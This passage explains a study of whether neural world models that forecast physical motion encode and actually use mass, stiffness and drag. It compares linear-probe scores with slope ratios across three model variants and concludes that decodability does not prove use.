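in time T. For the 0.8 seconds of these forecasts, the factor after v falls from 0.66 at the lowest drag to 0.24 at the highest. A model could store this distance as a single number and forecast well. To get drag out of it, a probe would have to divide by the speed, which a linear probe can't do. It is the same difficulty that hid the colour of Othello discs from linear probes.

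Tan and colleagues also compared three models on tests chosen so that each quantity would affect the outcome. For mass and stiffness, the slope ratio in these tests refers to the predicted effect of a push, and for drag it refers to the predicted glide after release.

| Quantity | Model | R², linear probe | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | baseline | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Mass | extra targets | 0.48 | 0.23 |
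| Mass | given the true values | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Stiffness | baseline | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Stiffness | extra targets | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Stiffness | given the true values | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Drag | baseline | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Drag | extra targets | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Drag | given the true values | 0.70 | 0.55 |

The extra targets raised the decoding score for drag from 0.06 to 0.41 but hardly changed the forecasts. Scores for mass rose on both measures, though its slope ratio was still less than a quarter of the correct value. Decoding and use in the forecasts stayed close together only for stiffness, presumably because the models had to predict the force peak itself. The claim that the network learned stiffness therefore applies to both its codes and its forecasts, while for drag the extra targets support only the claim about the codes.

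Even models that received the true mass used only about half of it when predicting the effect of a push. To find out why, Tan and colleagues froze the trained models and fitted new prediction networks on top. Networks trained to predict future codes had an error of 0.34, where 1 means predicting no effect, while those trained to predict the effect of the push had an error of 0.19. They conclude that the training objective limits the predictions more than the content of the codes does.

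Their appendix reports the same test on the baseline model, whose codes reveal little about mass, and the error again fell to 0.19. The slope ratio for mass, however, was 0.60 with the more readable codes and 0.06 with the baseline's. The two prediction networks were equally accurate on average, although mass affected one network's forecasts and barely affected the other's. Accurate forecasts, like a high probe score, therefore don't prove that a network uses a particular variable. Testing that requires varying the variable and checking whether the forecasts change.
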